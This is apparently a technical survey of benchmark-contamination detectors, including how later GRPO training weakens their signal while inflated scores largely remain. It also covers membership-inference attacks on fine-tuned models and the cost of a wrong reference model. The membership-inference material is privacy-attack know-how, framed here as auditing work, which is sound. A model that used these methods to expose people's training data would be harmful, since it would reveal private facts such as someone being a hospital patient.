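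Formatting probably doesn't explain Fast-DetectGPT's success, though. On three collections with almost no formatting differences, its macro-F1 was 0.91 to 1.00 (the measure combines missed texts and false alarms, and 1 is best). On the three arXiv collections, where formatting differed most, it was only 0.79 to 0.87.

These results look much better than those of Nakajima and Mizuno, although both studies used scientific abstracts. One likely reason is that Voznyuk and Grabovoy chose texts that models had written from a title or prompt, and left out rewrites of human texts because these stay closer to human writing.

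Three of the benchmarks build on one another, so they allow a rough comparison across generations of models. The latest, from 2025, added texts from newer models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

| Benchmark | Fast-DetectGPT, peer reviews | Binoculars, peer reviews | Fast-DetectGPT, abstracts | Binoculars, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.987 | 0.924 | 0.824 | 0.738 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.965 | 0.922 | 0.786 | 0.702 |
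| COLING-2025 | 0.946 | 0.804 | 0.868 | 0.733 |

On peer reviews, both detectors did worse on the newest collection, and Binoculars did considerably worse. On abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT did better on the newest collection than on either older one, and Binoculars hardly changed. The collections differ in more than their generating models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of newer models, but it shows no sign of a general collapse in detection performance between these model generations.

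## Do contamination detectors survive further training?

Reinforcement learning can erase much of the evidence that a model trained on test questions while preserving most of its inflated test score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models that had trained on half the questions of six benchmarks. For their main model, the best detector's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.80 after a short GRPO run on unrelated questions, and to 0.72 after a longer one. Further SFT on clean data did not have this effect. If test questions enter training only at the RL stage, likelihood scores detect them little better than guessing, even before any further training.

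Benchmark contamination occurs when a benchmark's test questions appear in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because text collected from the web often includes the questions, or because a developer adds them to raise a score. Either way, the benchmark overstates how well the model handles new problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents recent base models that reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers, although neither was in the input.

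### How the detectors score a question

An auditor usually has a benchmark's questions and final answers but lacks the worked solutions on which the developer trained the model. Wang and colleagues therefore had the suspect model answer each question eight times, scored every response, and averaged the eight scores. Let φ be the average log-probability per token that a model gives a response to the question. Four of the detectors are:

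loss score = φ(deployed model)

Min-K% = average log-probability of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

Ref = φ(deployed model) − φ(reference model)

LiRA = φ(deployed model) / φ(reference model)

The loss score is the negative of the loss, so a value close to zero suggests contamination. Min-K%, here with K = 20, uses only the 20% of tokens the model finds least likely, because a familiar text should contain few surprising tokens. Ref is the difference Δ from the first section. LiRA uses a ratio instead of a difference, and a low ratio suggests membership. The name LiRA usually refers to a likelihood-ratio test, but Ref is closer to that test because the logarithm of a likelihood ratio is a difference. Both detectors use Bespoke-Stratos-7B as the reference, an open reasoning model that stayed the same in all the experiments.

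Suppose a response has ten tokens, eight with a log-probability of −0.1, one with −1.6 and one with −2.0. The loss score is −0.44 and Min-20% is −1.8. If the reference model's average log-probability is −0.55, Ref is 0.11 and LiRA is 0.80.

### GRPO after contaminated SFT

The six benchmarks cover mathematics and science. Wang and colleagues randomly split each into members and non-members. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every member question, so the model saw each member 15 times. A larger reasoning model wrote the solutions. They then ran GRPO on about 4,000 clean mathematics problems (64 steps) or 10,000 (156 steps). The table shows average AUROCs for the five detectors that worked at first.

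| Detector | After contaminated SFT | After 64 steps of GRPO | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.718 |
| Loss score | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.508 |
| Min-K% | 0.750 | 0.613 | 0.509 |
| Max-K% (the most probable tokens) | 0.698 | 0.524 | 0.516 |
| Ref | 0.655 | 0.601 | 0.610 |

None of the other five detectors exceeded 0.56 even before GRPO, so their scores had little room to fall. One of them checks whether the model can complete a question from its first part, and another checks whether the model's answers resemble one another.

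These averages weight each benchmark equally, so the three benchmarks with only 30 or 40 questions each determine half of every figure in the table, though they contain just 100 of the 1,244 questions. With 15 members and 15 non-members, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. On one of the small benchmarks, LiRA even improved from 0.82 to 0.88 after 64 steps. The three larger benchmarks, with 198 to 674 questions each, give less noisy estimates.

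| Model and detector, larger benchmarks only | After contaminated SFT | After 64 steps of GRPO | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LiRA | 0.864 | 0.800 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, loss score | 0.700 | 0.591 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiRA | 0.776 | 0.695 | 0.648 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, loss score | 0.731 | 0.677 | 0.612 |

The decline is still clear, but it is smaller for Llama than the six-benchmark averages suggest. In those averages, Llama's LiRA score falls from 0.873 to 0.546.

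The effect also varies with model size and subject. After 64 steps, LiRA lost 0.08 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.04 on a 14-billion-parameter one. The loss score of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.937 to 0.887 on non-scientific questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 0.649 to 0.543 on programming tasks.

How much these losses matter depends on what the auditor wants to prove. To identify individual leaked questions, a detector needs a low false positive rate. Under the normal curves used earlier, LiRA's averages would mean catching 28% of leaked questions at a 1% false positive rate after SFT, 13% after the short GRPO run and 7% after the long one. To show that a benchmark leaked at all, an auditor can pool the questions. On OlympiadBench, the largest of the six benchmarks, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is only about 0.02, so LiRA's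 AUROC of 0.66 after 156 steps is still strong evidence of a leak. However, pooling requires comparable questions known to be absent from the training data, and an auditor has none if the whole benchmark leaked.

### The inflated score mostly remains

The weaker detection would be harmless if GRPO had made the model forget the test questions. One can check whether it did by comparing the contaminated model with one trained the same way but without the member questions. The figures below are average accuracies on single attempts.

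| Model | Stage | Clean SFT | Contaminated SFT | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before GRPO | 38.4% | 47.2% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After GRPO | 40.5% | 45.5% | 5.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before GRPO | 33.3% | 40.7% | 7.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After GRPO | 35.4% | 41.7% | 6.3 points |

Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points of Qwen's inflation remain after GRPO, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean model before it. When both models have had GRPO, the difference is 5.0 points. GRPO therefore removed some of Qwen's inflation but left more than half, and it left most of Llama's.

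Two other tests provide evidence against forgetting. Putting the member questions back into the GRPO data did not restore detection for Qwen. Its average LiRA score was 0.749, lower than after GRPO on clean data alone. After four more epochs of SFT on clean data, the detectors still worked, and average accuracy was 47.5%. The amount of additional clean training therefore can't explain the loss of detection.

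### Why the gap between members and non-members shrinks

When a model scores its own responses, the average loss is roughly the entropy of its output, as explained earlier. The loss score therefore measures how certain the model is when it answers a question. Contaminated SFT makes the model more certain on members than on non-members. GRPO then makes it more certain on both, but the loss on non-members starts higher and so has more room to fall.

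Suppose the average loss is 0.30 nats on members and 0.40 on non-members, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. The AUROC is then 0.76. If GRPO lowers the averages to 0.15 and 0.17 and the standard deviation to 0.06, the AUROC drops to 0.59 because the two groups' losses overlap more.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to clipping, a common safeguard in RL. An RL program samples a batch of responses and then updates the model several times, so it weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling. Clipping stops a token from influencing the update further once this ratio has moved too far. Wang and colleagues compared GRPO with RAFT, which trains the model on its own correct responses, and RAFT++, which adds the weighting and clipping to RAFT. Before this training, the loss score had an average AUROC of 0.755.

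| Method | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | – | 0.775 |
| RAFT++ | 0.576 | 0.744 |
| GRPO | 0.613 | 0.733 |

The pattern fits the explanation well, but training stopped after 64 steps or just before the model collapsed. If the runs without clipping collapsed early, they had less time to change the scores. The experiment also used only one base model.

The accompanying theory considers how a single small update of size η changes the loss on correct responses to one question:

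change in average loss = −η × (average push per token) + η × Cov(loss, total push)

The push is how strongly the update raises a response's log-probability. The first term is the direct effect of making correct responses more probable. The second, the covariance, reflects a change in which correct responses the model gives. If the push is stronger for responses that already had a low loss, the covariance is negative and the average loss falls further. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping makes the covariance more negative for non-members, because their correct responses vary more and clipping affects improbable responses most.

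This derivation holds only in a tabular setting, where the model has separate parameters for every context and learning about one question cannot affect another. It also assumes that RL trains on the benchmark questions. In the main experiment, GRPO on unrelated problems changed the scores on benchmark questions, which could not happen in a tabular model. The argument also relies partly on experimental results to decide which term is larger. The ablation is therefore better evidence for the role of clipping than the derivation is.

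### The scored text changed too

The detectors score fresh responses, so GRPO changed both the deployed model and the text it was scoring. The drop in AUROC combines these two effects. To separate them, an auditor would have to store the responses from before GRPO and rescore them with the updated model. The two effects could differ a lot, since Nguyen and colleagues found opposite perplexity trends for new and old solutions.

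Before GRPO, the loss score's AUROC was 0.755 on responses but only 0.52 on question text, so Wang and colleagues had good reason to score responses. GRPO hardly changed response length, so they also ruled that out as the cause.

Knowing the exact training text would make an audit much easier. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B on competition problems with their reference solutions and scored those same solutions. After only two epochs, the loss had an AUROC of 0.908. The models and problems differ from those of Wang and colleagues, but the comparison suggests that an auditor who must rely on the model's own responses has a much weaker signal.

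That signal can be weak even without later training. Wang and colleagues also took four models that could already reason well and gave them SFT on member questions and worked solutions as a final step. Average accuracy rose by 3 to 12 points, but LiRA's average AUROC was only between 0.52 and 0.66. Log-probabilities had risen by similar amounts on members and non-members, which suggests that the models had learned something about this type of problem, so some of the accuracy gain may be real skill. The results don't show how much, because they don't separate accuracy on members from accuracy on non-members. Detection worked better on general-knowledge questions, where the loss score reached an AUROC of 0.76 for the largest model.

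### When the inflation itself fades

Contamination early in pre-training can produce the opposite pattern, in which the inflated score disappears and later returns. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pre-training four base models, of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens, with a clean and a contaminated version of each. The contaminated version's first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks).

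The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in training, but fell to about the same level as the clean models' scores after the remaining 23 billion tokens. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, using either SFT or GRPO. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in all but one of the reported cases and reached about 4 points for the smallest model. Clean post-training apparently used knowledge that was no longer visible in the base models' scores.

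The individual gaps are uncertain. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at accuracies between 30% and 70% the 95% interval for a difference between two models extends about 3.5 to 3.8 points either way, and a 2-point gap is well within that range. The formula treats the two models' results as independent even though both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the intervals too wide. But it also leaves out variation between training runs, which would widen them. The main evidence for the finding is that the gap has the same direction across models and tasks.

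After SFT, the contaminated models regained an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had a smaller advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Part of the gap after GRPO may therefore be a general improvement from having seen good examples in the format of the test.

Other pre-training experiments also show that scores can return to normal. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and found that the effect of even 144 exposures to a question could disappear. This required more than five times the data that the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting but cautions that intensive contamination may leave a lasting effect. Given Kocyigit and Yildirim's results, a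 normal score from a base model is weak evidence that its fine-tuned version will also score normally.

These pre-training experiments didn't test whether likelihood detectors could still find the leaked questions, so they don't show whether the detectable trace fades before the score inflation does, or whether a detector would have flagged contamination while the scores looked normal. Wang and colleagues measured both the trace and the inflation after GRPO and found that the trace faded much more.

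### Test questions in the RL stage

A test question can also enter training as an RL prompt. The model then writes its own solutions, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. Training never directly raises the probability of a reference solution, so a detector that scores the reference solution gets little signal.

Dai and colleagues tested this by mixing 64 member problems into a set of 640 GRPO prompts and holding out 64 similar problems as non-members. They compared GRPO with SFT at equal numbers of exposures.

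| Training | AUROC of the loss | Change from base model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.491 | – |
| SFT, 1 epoch | 0.661 | +0.170 (0.102 to 0.245) |
| SFT, 2 epochs | 0.908 | +0.417 (0.335 to 0.508) |
| GRPO, 10 steps | 0.493 | +0.002 (−0.008 to 0.013) |
| GRPO, 20 steps | 0.494 | +0.003 (−0.009 to 0.016) |

After 20 steps, GRPO had raised the loss on the reference solutions by 0.56 nats per token for members and by the same amount, to within 0.01 nats, for non-members. The scores had not separated the two groups before this training.

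The model's behaviour was more informative. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. The true size of the resulting 8.2-point gap may be small (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9), but the result suggests that contamination detection should take into account how a model answers.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, propose such a detector, called Self-Critique. It tests whether the model can depart from its first solution:

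1. The model answers the question, always taking the most probable token. The detector records the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position.
2. The model sees its answer and a request to solve the question in a different way. The detector again records the entropies.
3. The detector compares the two sequences of entropies, E₁ and E₂, after padding the shorter one with zeros:

score = cosine similarity of E₁ and E₂ × (shorter length / longer length)

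A high score means the second answer had nearly the same pattern of uncertainty as the first, which suggests that RL has narrowed the model to one way of solving the question. For example, if E₁ is (1.0, 0.2, 0, 0.8) and E₂ is (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0.9), the score is 0.99. If E₂ is instead (0.9, 0.1, 0.7), the cosine similarity is 0.62, and the length ratio of 3/4 reduces the score to 0.47.

Tao and colleagues tested the detector on two sets of competition mathematics problems and two sets of artificial logic puzzles. Across the four sets, Self-Critique averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 for perplexity and 0.49 and 0.42 for Min-K%. The mathematics sets had only 30 questions each, so an AUROC of 0.72 on one of them has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90. Tao and colleagues computed intervals by resampling for one of the puzzle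 sets, which had 100 questions.

| Detector, logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) | 0.64 (0.52–0.75) |
| Min-K% | 0.50 (0.37–0.61) | 0.35 (0.24–0.47) |
| Recall (change in likelihood after an unrelated prefix) | 0.62 (0.51–0.72) | 0.62 (0.50–0.74) |
| Entropy-Noise (change in entropy after an unrelated prefix) | 0.77 (0.67–0.86) | 0.45 (0.33–0.56) |
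| Self-Critique | 0.67 (0.56–0.76) | 0.67 (0.55–0.77) |

Self-Critique and Recall each had the same AUROC on both models, and Self-Critique's was slightly higher than Recall's. However, Self-Critique's intervals overlap with perplexity's on both models, and Entropy-Noise did better on Qwen. The results support Self-Critique as a modest improvement, but it is still far from reliable enough to justify accusing a developer over a single question.

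Contamination from pre-training can make contamination from RL harder to detect. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with RL on half the GSM8K test questions, many of which had probably already appeared in its pre-training data. Self-Critique's AUROC was 0.59 over all questions, but 0.88 on the 10% of questions with the least sign of earlier exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random 10%. A model pre-trained on a question may repeat its first solution whether or not the question was also in the RL data.

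Self-Critique needs no reference model, and it works almost as well with the probabilities of only the three most likely tokens, which some APIs provide. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses no probabilities. It samples several answers to a question and measures how many edits separate the most similar ones, since RL makes a model's answers to its training questions more alike. Without a reference model there is no reference drift in the narrow sense, but later training can still change how varied a model's answers are. Neither team appears to have tested its detector after a further update.

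### What a snapshot from before RL adds

An auditor who has the model from just before RL can measure what RL changed. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIBA, a detector that samples answers from the model before and after RL. It combines each version's accuracy on a question with several measures of how far their probabilities differ. A classifier trained on questions known to be in or out of the RL training data turns these into a score.

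In four tests on Qwen models trained with GRPO or DAPO, DIBA had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84. Likelihood detectors, including versions that subtracted the earlier model's score, had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.65. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, DIBA caught 7% to 15% of members. That rate is hard to measure with 508 questions in total, because a single false alarm would exceed it.

The result depended strongly on whether the model had learned anything from a question.

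| Questions | DIBA's AUROC across four tests |
|---|---|
| Solved every time before and after RL | 0.49–0.55 |
| Never solved before or after RL | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

If all the sampled answers to a question receive the same reward, GRPO assigns each of them zero advantage, so training on the question changes the model little and leaves little evidence for a detector. Missing such a question matters less, because it probably did little to inflate the model's score.

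These figures are close to a best case, because the classifier learned from members and non-members of the same kind as those in the test, and training ran for up to 60 epochs. Early in training, DIBA did little better than chance. Liu and colleagues still report AUROCs above 0.7 in favourable cases with classifiers trained on other public data, though results were less stable when the RL algorithm differed.

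### When to audit and what to keep

An audit for contamination introduced during SFT should take place after SFT and before RL. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 64 steps of GRPO removed most of the loss score's advantage over guessing on Qwen2.5-7B. An audit for contamination introduced during RL has to wait until the contamination has had a detectable effect on the model, and it works best with the pre-RL model for comparison. The snapshot taken between the two stages is the most important one to keep because both audits can use it.

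The base model from before SFT is also worth keeping, because an auditor can use it to check whether a question already had a low loss or a high success rate, as with the GSM8K questions that obscured Self-Critique's signal. If RL runs in several rounds, the developer needs a snapshot from before each round. Storing the sampled responses with each snapshot takes little space and would let an auditor distinguish a change in the model's probabilities from a change in what it writes.

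Benchmark scores also need checking after post-training, because Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models looked normal until then. Outsiders seldom have an uncontaminated copy of the model for comparison, but they can change the questions slightly. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated an earlier test, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% on familiar tasks to 68.0% on altered versions. Such a drop may reflect heavy training on similar tasks, so it doesn't prove that the exact questions leaked.

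Wang and colleagues call on developers to release more intermediate training checkpoints. Without them, an outside auditor can test only the final model, and a likelihood score near chance is then very weak evidence that its training data were clean.

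## What does the wrong reference cost in membership inference?

A mismatched reference model can lower the AUROC of a membership test by 0.01 to 0.3. Methods that average over a whole text lose the least AUROC, but they detect few members even with the right reference. More sensitive methods tend to lose more, and with a badly chosen reference they may do no better than a method that uses no reference. These figures come from experiments that swapped one reference for another. Nobody appears to have tracked a fine-tuned language model through several updates to measure how long evidence about its earlier training data lasts.

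### Membership inference as a privacy audit

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model on 10,000 patient letters and shares the model. If someone who has a letter can use the model to tell that it was in the training data, they learn that the person it describes was a patient there. An auditor can run the same test before release by scoring letters that were in the training data and letters that were not, then counting how many of the training letters are correctly identified at a low false positive rate. Both groups have to come from the same source, because otherwise a high AUROC may only mean that the test can distinguish two kinds of letter.

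Fine-tuning data is easier to detect than pre-training data, because owners usually train on a small collection several times. But the deployed model's loss alone is a poor test. A routine appointment reminder that was not in the training data might have a loss of 1.3 nats per token, while a letter about a rare disease that was in it might have 3.2, which makes the reminder look more like a member. If the original model, used as the reference, had losses of 1.5 and 3.6, then fine-tuning lowered them by 0.2 and 0.4, and the letter about the disease looks more like a member. Subtracting the reference model's loss corrects for how hard each text was to predict before fine-tuning.

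Chen and colleagues measured how much a reference model helps membership inference. They fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic texts in the style of Khan Academy lessons. The fine-tuned model's loss alone separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.568. Subtracting the original model's loss raised this to 0.692, and taking the ratio of the two losses instead raised it to 0.703. Their method, window-based comparison (WBC), reached 0.837.

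### How much of the change marks membership?

Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.393 nats per token on members and by 0.331 on non-members. Most of the drop on members came from learning the style and vocabulary of the lessons, which helps on any lesson. Only the 0.062-nat difference, about 16% of the drop on members, came from training on those particular texts.

If the per-text averages are normally distributed, a gap of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.692 imply a standard deviation of about 0.09 nats in each group. The membership signal is therefore smaller than the ordinary variation in how much texts benefit from fine-tuning.

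A few extreme tokens cause much of this variation. Chen and colleagues compared the two models' losses on more than 10 million tokens. Most differences were close to zero, but 1.77% of members' tokens lay more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution. The largest drops in loss were about equally common in members and non-members. This makes sense because a token's loss falls that far only if the token appears throughout the training data, as a technical term might.

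The difference between members and non-members was clearest among tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the original had. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the domain's usual vocabulary, which lowers the probability of other tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that these other tokens lose less probability in members, because training also raised the probability of those exact tokens.

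### Counting votes instead of averaging

WBC slides a window over the text and, at each position, sums each model's loss over the tokens in the window. A window counts as evidence of membership if the reference model's total is higher by any margin. The score is the share of windows that meet this condition, averaged over ten window lengths from 2 to 40 tokens.

The following loss differences for five windows are invented.

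| Text | Difference in each window | Average | Votes for membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | +0.2, +0.1, +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 | 0.14 | 4 of 5 |
| Non-member | −0.2, −0.1, +3.0, −0.3, +0.1 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 |

The non-member has the higher average because one window contains a term that the model learned from other texts, but that window still counts as only one vote.

Counting signs discards information, so it pays only if extreme values are common. A standard result in statistics compares the two approaches:

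relative efficiency = 4 × f(0)² × variance

Here f(0) is the height of the distribution's curve at its centre. If the formula gives 2, counting signs needs half as many observations as averaging. It gives 0.64 for a normal distribution, where averaging is better, and 1.6 for the heavy-tailed t-distribution used earlier. Chen and colleagues expect 2 to 5 for their data. The formula assumes independent observations, and overlapping windows are not independent, but counting signs also did better in their experiment. WBC's AUROC dropped from 0.837 to 0.705 when they averaged the differences instead.

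A longer window collects more of the membership signal but is also more likely to include an extreme token. If 2% of tokens are extreme and they fall at random, 8% of four-token windows contain at least one, compared with 48% of 32-token windows. With a single window length, the AUROC was 0.834 at 4 tokens and 0.702 at 32. The number of windows matters too. On texts cut to 64 tokens, which contain fewer windows, WBC reached only 0.606.

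### Replacing the reference

To see what a wrong reference does, one can split the score into two parts, as Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, do:

score = (loss under original − loss under deployed) + (loss under wrong reference − loss under original)

The first bracket is the score an auditor would get with the right reference. The second is unrelated to membership if neither the original nor the wrong reference trained on the text. Its average shifts every score equally, but its variation from text to text adds noise. If the second bracket had a standard deviation of 0.09 nats and were independent of the first, the AUROC of simple subtraction in the Pythia experiment would fall from 0.69 to 0.64.

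Chen and colleagues tested four substitutes on the same fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and the same Khan Academy texts. They measured detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Reference model | Ratio, AUROC | WBC, AUROC | Ratio, detection | WBC, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia-2.8B | 0.703 | 0.837 | 3.7% | 14.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.692 | 0.774 | 3.4% | 7.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.695 | 0.769 | 3.7% | 7.1% |
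| Pythia-160M | 0.656 | 0.692 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.685 | 0.673 | 3.8% | 4.4% |

With Pythia-1.4B as the reference, WBC loses 0.063 of AUROC and about half of its detections, while the ratio loses only 0.011 of AUROC. With GPT-J, a model from a different family, WBC has a slightly lower AUROC than the ratio. A poor reference is still much better than none, since WBC without a reference reaches an AUROC of only 0.569.

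Chen and colleagues attribute the GPT-J result to differences in architecture and in how the two models split text into tokens, which disturb comparisons over a few tokens but average out over a whole text. Counting signs may add to the problem. Raising every difference by the same amount preserves the gap between the averages for members and non-members, but changes the gap between their shares of votes. Suppose window differences have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0.30 for members and 0.25 for non-members. About 62% and 60% of windows then vote for membership. If a weaker reference adds 2 to every difference, the shares become 98.9% and 98.8%. The random variation in the shares also shrinks, but the gap relative to that variation falls to about a third of its earlier value.

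This could explain part of the loss with Pythia-160M, which is much weaker than the original, but not the result for Pythia-6.9B. A stronger reference should bring the votes closer to an even split, yet Pythia-6.9B hurt WBC's performance about as much as Pythia-1.4B did, so differences between the models on individual texts must matter too.

### Looking only where the model is wrong

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use the original model as the reference but consider only error positions, where the deployed model's top choice is not the token that actually follows. Training pushes the correct token up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets 19 times the push of one with a probability of 0.95. The trace of training should therefore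 be strongest where the model still makes mistakes.

Their method, EZ-MIA, adds up the log-probability increases since fine-tuning at these positions (P) and the decreases (N):

score = P / N

If the changes at four error positions are +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, then P is 0.9, N is 0.3 and the score is 3.

On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, EZ-MIA had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.810 for subtracting the average losses. At a false positive rate of 1%, EZ-MIA caught 66.3% of members, while subtracting the average losses caught 5.2%. These figures are not comparable with those for WBC. Chen and colleagues found that both WBC and the ratio performed close to chance on a fine-tuned GPT-2, so the data and training settings in the two papers clearly differed a great deal in how much they revealed about membership. Neither paper tests the two methods side by side.

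At error positions in GPT-2-XL, fine-tuning on news articles raised log-probabilities by about 0.3 nats on members and by less than 0.05 on non-members. Almost all of the change was therefore specific to the training texts and marked membership, whereas in the Pythia experiment most of it was adaptation to the domain.

Ilić and colleagues also tried other references for this GPT-2-XL model, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

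| Reference model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2-XL | 0.895 |
| GPT-2-XL trained on the deployed model's own output | 0.891 |
| GPT-2-XL trained on Wikipedia articles | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT-2, a much smaller relative | 0.789 |
| GPT-2-XL with random weights | 0.591 |
| The deployed model itself | 0.500 |

The Wikipedia version represents a reference with the right ancestry but some unrelated training, and using it reduces performance by only 0.031. Changing to a smaller model reduces performance by more than three times as much.

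Training a reference on the deployed model's own output is meant to improve on the original, but here it did not help. A reference trained on the domain but not on the members would cancel the effect of domain adaptation and leave mainly the membership signal. Auditors can build one if they have more texts from the same source, but outsiders rarely have them, so some methods use the deployed model to generate substitute texts.

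At a false positive rate of 10%, the non-members that EZ-MIA flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The original model, which served as the reference, also happened to predict them unusually badly. A less suitable reference would presumably produce more such errors.

A mismatch can also make the old threshold useless, even if the ranking stays the same. If a slightly weaker reference adds 0.15 nats to each of the four changes in the example, P becomes 1.25 and N becomes 0.05, so the score rises from 3 to 25. An auditor who kept the old threshold would flag far too many texts.

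### Another version of the same model as reference

An auditor is more likely to have a different version of the right model than a model from another family. Jun and No tested this case with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides instead of generating text from left to right. They fine-tuned it separately on 1,000 documents from each of six sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv. Their method, JUMP, masks the 64 positions where the original model's predictions are least certain and averages the log-probability differences there. It limits each difference to between −0.41 and +0.41 nats so that no single token dominates.

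| Reference used for scoring | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA-8B | 0.902 | 46.6% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.695 | 6.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.695 | 6.7% |
| Distilled version, 5.4 billion parameters | 0.605 | 2.3% |

When two later versions of the same model serve as the reference, the method loses half of its advantage over guessing and about six-sevenths of its detections. A variant of JUMP that uses only the deployed model had an AUROC of 0.609, so the distilled reference was no better than using none. The AUROC changed by less than 0.01 when Jun and No used other versions to select the positions but kept the original for scoring, so the choice of positions does not explain the losses.

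One likely reason that using another version lowered the score by 0.21 here, while using the Wikipedia-trained GPT-2-XL lowered it by only 0.03, is that the membership signal was small compared with the mismatch. Fine-tuning lowered LLaDA's loss on non-members by only 0.10 nats and left the loss on members about 0.085 nats lower still. Instruction training may well have shifted the substitute references' loss by more than that. JUMP's limit on each difference could also weaken the signal. If fine-tuning raised a token's log-probability by 0.2 on a member and 0.1 on a non-member, and the mismatch adds 0.5 to both, both differences are capped at 0.41 and become identical. No experiment separates these explanations, and results from diffusion models may not carry over to ordinary language models.

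The signal's strength depends heavily on how the owner trained the model. JUMP with the original reference was barely better than guessing after one epoch (0.526) but reached 0.732 after two. Low-rank adapters also leave a much weaker trace than full fine-tuning. On news articles, EZ-MIA identified 99.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate when Llama-2-7B was fully fine-tuned, but 17.6% when it was trained with an adapter. An auditor of a lightly trained model can therefore tolerate less error in the reference.

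### Doing without a reference model

Tests that use only the deployed model did poorly in most of these experiments. On Chen and colleagues' Khan Academy texts, no test based on the fine-tuned model alone exceeded an AUROC of 0.6.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results by estimating how much the model could still learn from a text. By the end of fine-tuning, more training would lower the loss on members only slightly. The test imitates one more training step by placing similar texts in the prompt, then measures how far the loss falls. A drop from 2.0 to 1.6 nats would suggest a non-member, and a drop from 1.5 to 1.45 a member. The auditor can take the similar texts from public sources or make them by masking or rewriting parts of the text being tested.

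In-context probing had an AUROC of 0.942 on a collection of medical conversations. Min-K%, the score based on the least probable tokens, reached 0.837 on the same data but only 0.595 on the Khan Academy texts. The medical model evidently exposed its training data much more than the Khan Academy model did, so the 0.942 does not show that in-context probing beats WBC or EZ-MIA.

Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, instead create a reference by changing the deployed model's temperature. A lower temperature imitates a model that has overfitted its training data. In one version of the test, a text counts as a likely member if its tokens become more probable at the lower temperature. If the only two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the log-probability of the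 first by 0.19 and lowers that of the second by 0.66. Because the reference is derived from the deployed model, it changes with every update. However, the method targets pre-training data, and lowering the temperature would also raise the probability of a predictable text that the model never saw.

### What successive versions reveal

An old snapshot of a model can become more useful when the model is updated, because the difference between the two versions isolates what the update added. Averages work the same way. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 100 employees, 50,000, then hires one more person and publishes a new average of 50,200. You can't learn much about anyone's salary from either figure alone, but from both you can calculate that the new employee earns 70,200 (101 × 50,200 − 100 × 50,000).

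Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, apply the same idea to trained models. They score a case under both versions and combine the results in one of two ways:

difference = loss under new version − loss under old version

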